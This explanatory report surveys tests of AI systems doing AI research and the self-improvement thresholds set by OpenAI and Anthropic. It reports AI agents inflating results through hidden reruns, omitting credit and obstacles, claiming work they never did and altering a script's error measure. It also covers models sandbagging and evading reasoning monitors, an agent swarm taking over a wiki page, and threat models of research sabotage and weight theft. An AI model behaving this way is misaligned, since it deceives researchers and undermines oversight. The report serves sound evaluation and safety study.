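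Asking developers not to train models to write fast kernels would be unrealistic, and the people who build these tests don't request this. Ouyang and colleagues suggest lower speed thresholds for use in training, and Prime Intellect says it is working towards models that are good at autonomous research.

Training models to score well on these tasks distorts the measurement less than it would in other evaluations, provided that the score matches real use. If a kernel gives correct results faster in a company's own system, the saving is real however the model learned to write it. The measurement becomes unreliable when the score doesn't match real use, as happened with KernelBench's positive inputs and the copied test questions in PostTrainBench. Stricter checks can catch much of this mismatch.

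Stricter checks can't show whether a legitimate improvement works at a larger scale. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains in AI have come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. A speedrun can't distinguish such an idea from a trick that works only at 124 million parameters. Developers learned that Muon was useful beyond the contest by training much larger models with it. A company that wants to know whether an agent's discovery will help its next model has to run the same kind of trial.

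## InnovationEval and other tests of complete research projects

People chose the model, wrote the starting code and set the target loss for the NanoGPT speedrun before any agent took part, so the agent only had to reduce the training time. Researchers working on a whole project also have to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it, and when to give up on an approach. A model can score near the top of a task-based test without making any of these decisions, so the test can be saturated while research still depends on people.

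*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites Alibaba's reported score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev, the version of PaperBench that doesn't run the agent's code. But on the paper's own test, the model fully met fewer than 40% of requests taken from researchers' real projects.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, examined how models earn high scores. They gave seven models 36 tasks, each with working but deliberately poor starting code, an expert's solution for comparison and an automatic score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for turning their ideas into working code. But a review of each model's best solution to each task, which relied on language models as judges, classed only 3 of the 252 solutions as new methods.

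Relying on known ideas is no drawback if the aim is a faster program. Most of the human gains in the NanoGPT speedrun also came from importing or adapting known ideas. But somebody had to invent those ideas, and a high score on such tasks is not evidence that a model could have done so. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that existing benchmarks were not enough to measure or forecast automated AI R&D. Several groups have tried to address this by testing models on whole research projects.

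### Epoch AI's InnovationEval

InnovationEval measures whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the agent had to find a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The published technique used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent knew nothing of SDPO and could achieve the same gain with a quite different method. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and interpret the experiments, and decide when to stop.

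Epoch AI still chose the subject and the measure of success, so the project wasn't completely open. But each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), 300 times as much as in PostTrainBench. Epoch AI scored the agent's improvement over the existing method as a percentage of SDPO's improvement, so the existing method counts as 0% and SDPO as 100%, much as in RE-Bench's scoring.

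GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from repeated runs that had nothing to do with the method. After leaving those out and comparing scores at similar training times, Owen and Bye put the share at 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement.

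To keep the agents from looking up the answer, Epoch AI cut off internet access and used models that had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Newer models that came out before the write-up was finished had probably seen it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the method, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published score, so the agents had trouble making even a known idea work, and a lack of ideas can't be their only obstacle.

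The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because SDPO was published because it worked, and teams whose ideas fail often publish nothing. An average team of human researchers with the same brief and chips might also fall well short of SDPO's gain. Several such teams would be a fairer baseline than one successful paper, but would cost far more.

### The agents' reports of their own results

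Both Sol and Fable 5 made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, so that random variation looked like improvement. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true value when scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

Both agents recognised in their working notes that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had relied on. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

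Whatever the cause, a person has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time the agent saves. An evaluator can block this trick, as Prime Intellect did in its speedrun test by requiring an average over eight runs, but a company that lets agents design their own experiments would have to notice the problem in each project.

### Unpublished questions, reviewed by the people who had answered them

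Conference reviewers can also judge a whole project, because they don't need a fixed metric. Intology reported that the ACL 2025 conference had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider such acceptances weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also easily submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

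Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked each paper's authors to review the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other called for a detector that identifies when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, GPUs for experiments and full web access.

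The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

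The agents lacked judgement. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then spent the remaining days arguing in a paper that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

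The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

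Two papers are a very small sample. Before the trial, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. Even if that estimate had been right, both papers would have been rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The low marks and the logs are more informative than the number of rejections. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose their own bias, since some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon.

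### ResearchGym, ARE-bench and Into the Unknown

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses much the same idea as InnovationEval, with more papers and a far smaller budget. ARE-bench covers single steps within a project. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics.

| Test | Source of tasks | Scoring | Main result |
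|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Five 2025 conference papers, with the new method removed | The papers' own evaluation scripts | GPT-5 beat the existing methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| ARE-bench | 75 requests from researchers' work with agents | Checklist of requirements | Best model met every requirement on 66.2% of tasks |
| Into the Unknown | 15 unpublished ideas from scientists | Scientists' conditions, checked by an AI judge | None of 135 papers met every condition |

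GPT-5 also beat the published method in its one successful ResearchGym run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. So agents in 2025 could already match good human work occasionally, but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern in their developers' own scaffolds. All these models are older than the ones Epoch AI tested, so the 1-in-15 success rate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

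ResearchGym's main score can also make an agent's result look better than it is, because Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the published method's score. Suppose an existing method scores 80 and the published one 84. An agent that reruns the existing method gets 80/84, or 95%, but would get 0% on InnovationEval's scale.

ARE-bench is closer to the way researchers use agents today. Lin and colleagues collected sessions in which researchers had worked with an agent on their own projects, and cut each session off at one request. The agent being tested receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions, and the files as they stood at that moment, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. In one task, the agent has to repair a training script. Two runs got training working again, but in one of them the agent also changed how the script measures the model's errors, so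 the script no longer followed the method of the paper it was for.

Models often fail to respect earlier decisions and existing files. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only what the request itself required and general good practice. When they also checked whether the work respected earlier decisions and existing files, the pass rates fell to between 28.4% and 40.0%. To pass a task, a model must meet every requirement, and tasks have about sixteen on average. A model that met each one independently 97% of the time would pass 61% of tasks, while a model at 92% would pass only 26%. This strict standard is reasonable because one wrong setting can be enough to spoil an experiment.

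For Into the Unknown, the scientists wrote down what a successful follow-up to their own paper would have to establish, and the agents saw these conditions in advance. Of the agents' 135 papers, 114 failed the honesty check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check more often than any other model, on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge, so a bias towards its own work could have contributed to its lead. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their trial. Their agents were allowed to report a negative result and were told to double-check their subagents' work, which may have helped.

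### Whether better elicitation would change the results

Low scores may partly reflect how the testers ran the agents. Two-thirds of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed thought limits of the scaffold might explain a failed run. A bug in the scaffold, an open-source program called OpenClaw, forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and each restart lost some context. The agents also had only six days, while the original authors had worked for months.

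As a check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found a better dataset than Opus had, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days. A fault in OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. A team with more time might still build a much better scaffold, and more reasoning effort had already improved the papers between the pilot and main runs.

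The objection is stronger for ResearchGym, where an agent typically had one GPU, up to 24 hours and $10 to $20 to run the model. It is weaker for Into the Unknown, where agents had no time limit and ran at their highest reasoning setting. If an agent stopped early, Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times so that it could finish.

Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI R&D. If Epoch AI tested a version with those limits, Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval may reflect the limits more than the underlying model's abilities, but Sol's 15% would be unaffected.

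All the whole-project tests also leave out the simplest form of elicitation, a person checking in from time to time. A supervisor would have noticed at once that an agent had stopped exploring after five hours instead of 42. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in their first speedrun project, and an AI company that wanted results would do the same. So even if agents can't yet run a project alone, as these tests suggest, the tests may underestimate how much agents speed up projects that people direct. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving known metrics.

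The problem persists with newer models. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a trial from November 2026 in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How well these tests resist targeting

A developer can't train a model on an answer that nobody has published. Relying on unpublished answers protects InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations better than secrecy protects a fixed set of tasks, but only for a while. The SDPO task was out of date before its results appeared, because GPT-6 Astra could answer it largely from memory. One of the two papers in the shadow evaluations is now also public. Evaluators therefore need new questions for each generation of models.

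New questions make progress harder to track. If one model achieves 15% of SDPO's gain and its successor achieves 30% of another paper's gain, the second paper may have been easier to match. Evaluators can solve this by also running the old model on the new question, since neither model will have seen the answer. This roughly doubles the cost of each round.

Expert judgement is the scarcer resource. A reviewer has to know the question well and spend days on the paper, which is why Kirgis and colleagues tested only two. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, reports that they spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. An AI judge is much faster. Lee and colleagues graded all 135 papers this way in about 63 hours of running time. But developers can also use an AI judge's scores as a reward in training, and a model trained that way may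 learn to raise its score instead of doing better research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected the agents' papers, but none of those papers was good, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Some groups openly want whole research projects to be used as training material. Garikaparthi and colleagues record every action an agent takes in ResearchGym, partly so that others can turn the records into training data. Lee and colleagues offer Into the Unknown as a testbed for training better agents. OpenRSI, an open research community with university partners, is turning real model-development projects into tasks with fixed automatic scores. One of its sample tasks takes 20,864 GPU-hours per run. A project with a fixed score resembles a larger PostTrainBench, and developers can optimise for it in the same way.

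Cost provides limited protection, because a leading company could afford to train on these tests. Training with as many attempts as *AceGRPO* used, at 3,000 GPU-hours each, would take about 77 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, roughly the price of chip time in PostTrainBench, that would cost $230 million, compared with less than $1 million for PostTrainBench itself. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Predicting most results instead of running every experiment could make the training much cheaper.

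If a model trained in this way did well on questions with no published answers, the higher score would reflect real research ability, and the warning would be justified. The greater weakness is that the results arrive late. Epoch AI's main results, published in October 2026, cover GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which newer models had already replaced. To get results before a company starts using a model in its own research, evaluators would need access to the model during development and a new question ready by then.

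## OpenAI: the self-improvement threshold and the automated researcher goal

OpenAI's safety policy treats AI systems that can do AI research as a possible cause of severe harm, but OpenAI has also set target dates for building them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. Ten weeks later, it rated a newly released model above the lower of its two danger thresholds for self-improvement.

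### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), each has two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from these same abilities, so the framework has always treated them as potentially beneficial as well as dangerous.

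In the April 2025 text of the framework, a model reaches High for self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The threshold is defined by how much more OpenAI's own staff get done, so a benchmark score can support the rating but can't establish it alone. A model that needs constant direction could still cross the threshold if it made every researcher productive enough.

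OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI R&D. A model reaches it by meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. At that pace, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, the step from o1 to o3, would take about four weeks.

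A fivefold speed-up is a very demanding threshold. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work even if it did its share instantly, and 89% if it did its share ten times as fast as people. The High threshold is much lower. Giving every researcher a full-time engineer would roughly double the technical staff but leave the number of chips unchanged, so research would probably go less than twice as fast. There is no level between the two, so a model that tripled the pace of research would still be rated High unless it also counted as a superhuman scientist.

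The lagging indicator also gives its warning late. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace before anyone could call the faster pace sustained.

### The intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher due in 2028 would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made this goal its "North Star". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with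 systems that could work indefinitely and as coherently as people.

The two goals and the two thresholds fit roughly on one scale.

| Goal or threshold | What the AI can do | Role of people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern (goal) | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Direct the work | OpenAI claimed it on September 6, 2026 |
| High (threshold) | Help each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Lead the research | OpenAI announced it on November 17, 2026 |
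| Automated researcher (goal) | Advance deep learning and alignment research | Supervise | Due March 2028 |
| Critical (threshold) | Do all of AI R&D, or speed it up fivefold | None required | Not reached |

OpenAI's intern goal and its High threshold describe nearly the same kind of system, a capable helper for someone who has already chosen the problem. The main difference is that OpenAI only has to show that the intern can do certain tasks, while High requires the help to make a large difference across the whole research staff. A system that completed three-day tasks but needed two days of checking each time would not reach High. A model that could only do one-hour tasks, but did hundreds of them a day without mistakes, might reach High without ever qualifying as an intern.

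The automated researcher goal and the Critical threshold overlap even more closely. OpenAI plans for people to supervise the system, but the threshold depends on what a model can do, so a system that could do all the research unsupervised would be Critical even if it had a supervisor. OpenAI is therefore aiming to build a system at or near its own highest danger level by March 2028.

OpenAI wrote in a September post that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. But it ended the post by calling progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission.

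### Ratings up to September 2026

OpenAI used four self-improvement tests for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from December 2025. Two were smaller versions of OpenAI's public tests, with 30 competitions from MLE-bench and 10 papers from PaperBench. The other two used the company's own work. In OpenAI PRs, the model had to reproduce code changes that staff had made, and in OpenAI-Proof Q&A it had to explain problems that had held up OpenAI's projects.

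OpenAI's models stayed below High in self-improvement through the first half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in self-improvement. OpenAI came to the same conclusion about the revised versions of Sol and Luna that it released in August.

OpenAI also introduced the RSI Index, an internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported this 16.2-point gain and described how Sol post-trained Luna, the cheapest model in the same family. Given a brief prompt that OpenAI called "fairly underspecified", Sol found the training configurations, chose the chips and ran the training script.

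This is close to what PostTrainBench measures, except that the result was part of a commercial product. The task was also narrow, since finding a configuration and running a script saves a researcher time but doesn't require inventing a training method. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the account. Sol's part in making Luna fits comfortably below the High threshold, because one successful training run is little evidence of how much every researcher gained.

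The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity. The model was below High in self-improvement, since OpenAI later described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first externally released model to reach that level. So when OpenAI announced its research intern three days after the launch, none of its released models had crossed the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's description covers only external releases, so the company may already have been using an unreleased model that had crossed it.

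OpenAI had also found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately score below its real ability, without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes low scores on danger tests less trustworthy, since they are reassuring only if the model was trying. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

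### The five tests behind GPT-6.2 Astra's rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) noted that the two models received different ratings for self-improvement but the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Passages quoted by thezvi show that OpenAI divided its self-improvement tests into an initial and a secondary stage.

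| Test | Stage | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that beats a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within limits on time and computing |
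| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and rank its predictions against reference solutions |

Unlike the initial tests, all three secondary tests require the model to train another model. This order is sensible for screening, because training runs are slow and expensive, and a model that can't find the bug in a failed experiment is unlikely to improve a training method.

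The secondary tests have public counterparts, so researchers elsewhere can run something similar, but models may have trained on similar tasks. The initial tests use OpenAI's own experiments and hardware, so other companies can't train on them and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat them. As with kernels, OpenAI has a commercial reason to make its models better at debugging, since failed experiments waste its researchers' time.

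thezvi called the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump and took it as a sign of how quickly a model can go from little help to a great deal of help. But the speedrun's record-setting code is public, so part of the rise could come from the model remembering past records.

The five tests cover the engineering and some of the running and analysis of experiments, but none measures what the High definition describes, which is the combined effect on every researcher at OpenAI. thezvi thought the tests didn't give a full picture on their own but were adequate when combined with staff experience of the model. That experience is informal, but it's the only evidence that bears directly on the definition.

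The two models are closer in capability than their ratings suggest. According to thezvi, Astra and Sol were very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, although other tests showed substantial differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost.

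OpenAI also wrote in the launch post that many of its employees use Sol as their default model for technical and non-technical work. A threshold based on total impact should account for this. If researchers use Sol for most of their everyday work and keep Astra for the hardest problems, Sol might contribute as much to OpenAI's research as Astra, despite its lower rating. Rating models one at a time also misses what they achieve together, such as when Astra plans a project and dozens of cheaper Sol agents carry it out.

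The card has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities, but the only self-improvement level it groups tests under is High. This gap is worrying because OpenAI is working towards an ability at or near Critical, and a test for it needs to exist some time before March 2028.

### What could go wrong with a High model

OpenAI considers two main ways a High model could do harm through its research work. It could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for instance by altering evaluation code, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about experiments. These contributions may look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but they could weaken the safety measures on future models if reviewers miss them. The model could also obtain credentials or model weights and operate without authorisation.

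The first of these doesn't require a model that plans sabotage. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Epoch AI saw similar behavior in InnovationEval. A researcher who reads such a report may base the next experiment on a result that doesn't hold.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model that crossed OpenAI's research threshold is therefore harder to check than the one before, which could widen the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues described. However, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the model.

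### The September account of work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence for the intern came mostly from records of how its staff used coding agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, these amounts would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, so those who run experiments may use more than the median suggests.

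The organisation also used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock per person each working day. Before June, the ratio had been below one.

However, running time is a poor measure of work. An agent that keeps adjusting the same few settings, as one did in Prime Intellect's speedrun project, still adds to OpenAI's total. The measure could also understate agents' work, since they often finish a task several times as fast as a person would. A ratio of 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research, but it does show that the staff find them useful enough to keep running, which is weaker evidence but still worth having.

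The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It also expected overall research progress to lag behind these figures, because the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

#### Changes in the mix of tasks

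OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into the six categories of Epoch AI's task list. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text.

That last finding is less reassuring than it looks, because a researcher could follow an agent's advice on every important decision while planning remained a tiny share of the total. Writing a training program takes thousands of lines, while deciding to scale up an experiment can take one sentence. To find out who makes the decisions, OpenAI would have to record how often agents propose the next experiment and how often people accept the proposal.

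The growth in technical help from agents also shows up outside their logs. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Colleagues reported that agents were very good at fixing research infrastructure problems.

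These records are better evidence than spending because they show that people stopped asking for help they used to need. They also concern almost the same skill as the Internal Research Debugging test, which is used as a danger indicator. When agents get better at finding out why an experiment failed, OpenAI's help desk gets fewer requests and the agents score higher on that test.

#### Success and intervention

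OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths, measured by how long a person would have needed. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

This is consistent with the claim to have an intern, since OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but it limits how much time the intern saves. One intervention might be a ten-second reply to a question or an hour spent finding a mistake, and both count the same in the rate. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days, and a figure covering a single working day is only indirect evidence about those.

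The agents also fail often, with iXBT giving a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A system with that success rate could still complete some tasks that take days. It would be useful to a researcher who can quickly tell good results from bad ones, but a poor choice for work that nobody had time to check.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This is reasonable when the aim is to count clear successes, but it probably makes the agents look better at research than they are. Research often has no clear outcome for weeks, and the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong on this kind of work.

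### The poll of 28 researchers

On November 18, the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI reported a poll that asked 28 researchers to choose between the company's newest model and a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model. All but one preferred the newest model.

The poll question closely matches the definition of High. The engineer corresponds to the definition's assistant, and the 2024 model to its 2024 baseline. A researcher who found the two options equally good would be saying that the new model had just reached the threshold. The poll matches the threshold more closely than any of the five tests do.

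A researcher's preference for a model over a new engineer is an imperfect measure of the model's impact. A new engineer needs time to learn the code, has opinions about the project and goes home in the evening, while a model is available at any hour and can work on several problems at once. Some of these advantages increase a researcher's output, but others only make the work more pleasant. Researchers could also overestimate how much they gain, as the developers in METR's randomised trial did.

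The choice is also hypothetical, because nobody at OpenAI works with a dedicated engineer and a two-year-old model. The researchers had to imagine how much they would get done. They may have compared today's model with their memories of 2024 models and given little thought to the engineer. Asking them to estimate how long a recent project would have taken under each arrangement would have made them consider both.

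If the 28 researchers who answered were a random sample, the share of the whole research staff who would choose the model is probably between 82% and 99%. The share could be lower if they were volunteers or heavy users of agents. But if only a minority of the staff would choose the model, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for 27 of the 28 to choose it.

The near-unanimous result suggests the warning may have come late. If OpenAI had polled its staff just as the typical researcher reached the threshold, roughly half would have preferred the model. Since almost everyone preferred it, the typical researcher may have reached the threshold earlier, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra or during the rapid growth in agent use over the summer. OpenAI could have found out by asking the same question about each new model.

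### Goal, threshold, test and verdict from one company

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the intern goal, written its definition, taken the measurements and announced the result. The site also pointed out that the definition is lenient, because it covers well-defined tasks that last days instead of months, with a person steering. The first objection also applies to the High rating, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, built or adapted the tests, chose whom to ask and decided what the evidence meant.

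OpenAI has an incentive to claim the intern goal early and the High threshold late. Reaching the goal on schedule is good news for staff and investors, while reaching High brings further obligations and unwelcome attention from regulators. As of September, OpenAI had claimed the goal but not the threshold. That does not by itself prove that incentives shaped its claims, because a system could match an intern and still fall short of a mid-career engineer.

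In November OpenAI acknowledged that its model had reached High, which was the less convenient answer. thezvi, usually a harsh critic of the company's safety work, praised it for admitting this instead of dodging the question. The evidence was ambiguous enough that OpenAI could have argued that the model should stay below the threshold for another few months. Still, a High rating isn't purely a drawback, since a company selling AI for difficult technical work may not mind customers knowing that its model performs like a mid-career engineer.

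Outside testing would make both kinds of claim easier to trust. In the biology section of the GPT-6.2 card, for example, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators for cybersecurity. thezvi's summary of the self-improvement tests mentions no outside evaluators, although OpenAI has the strongest interest in the results of those tests.

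An evaluator such as METR could run the debugging test on OpenAI's premises, using failed experiments that the evaluator chose. It could also write the survey and draw the sample of researchers. OpenAI could announce in advance what result would count as reaching Critical, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the scores.

### OpenAI's case for disclosure

OpenAI argues that people can't have a meaningful say in how AI develops unless they know how much AI already contributes to research inside the leading companies. Reports on incidents and safeguards are necessary but don't provide this information. OpenAI hopes that publishing its early figures and methods will encourage other companies to do the same and lead to shared measurement standards. It also wants governments to require companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and plans to keep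 publishing even if they don't.

This is a strong argument, because almost everything the public knows about automated research inside OpenAI comes from the company, and imperfect figures at least give critics something specific to question. The figures also reveal little that would help a competitor. Another laboratory can't learn how to build a better agent from the fact that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so disclosing such figures largely avoids the problem that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic raised about publishing a roadmap.

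But voluntary disclosure lets a company choose what it reveals, so it can be open about how productive its agents are and less open about what else they do. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged, a few days before the September account, that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. This is a good reason for the legal requirement that OpenAI itself supports, provided the law also specifies what companies must report.

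The September account included one finding that OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish. On August 7, the company restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly moved their experiments to models that the new rules didn't cover, so restricting a single dangerous model may do little to slow a company's research overall.

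## Anthropic: from research tests to measured acceleration

Anthropic has moved towards a threshold based on how fast AI is advancing, whereas OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps each researcher. Anthropic made this change as its models became too capable for the research tests, turning first to staff surveys and then to its models' rate of improvement. By November 2026, METR estimated that this rate had almost doubled.

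### The thresholds of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had a single threshold for AI R&D. A model would reach it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale up. In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, because the second ability is much more advanced and requires different safeguards.

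Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration by growth in effective training compute, which combines the number of chips with algorithmic efficiency. Halving the computing an algorithm needs for the same result doubles effective compute. A model would cross the threshold if the world's most capable model gained as much effective compute in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold would be more than a thousandfold growth in one year (35² = 1,225).

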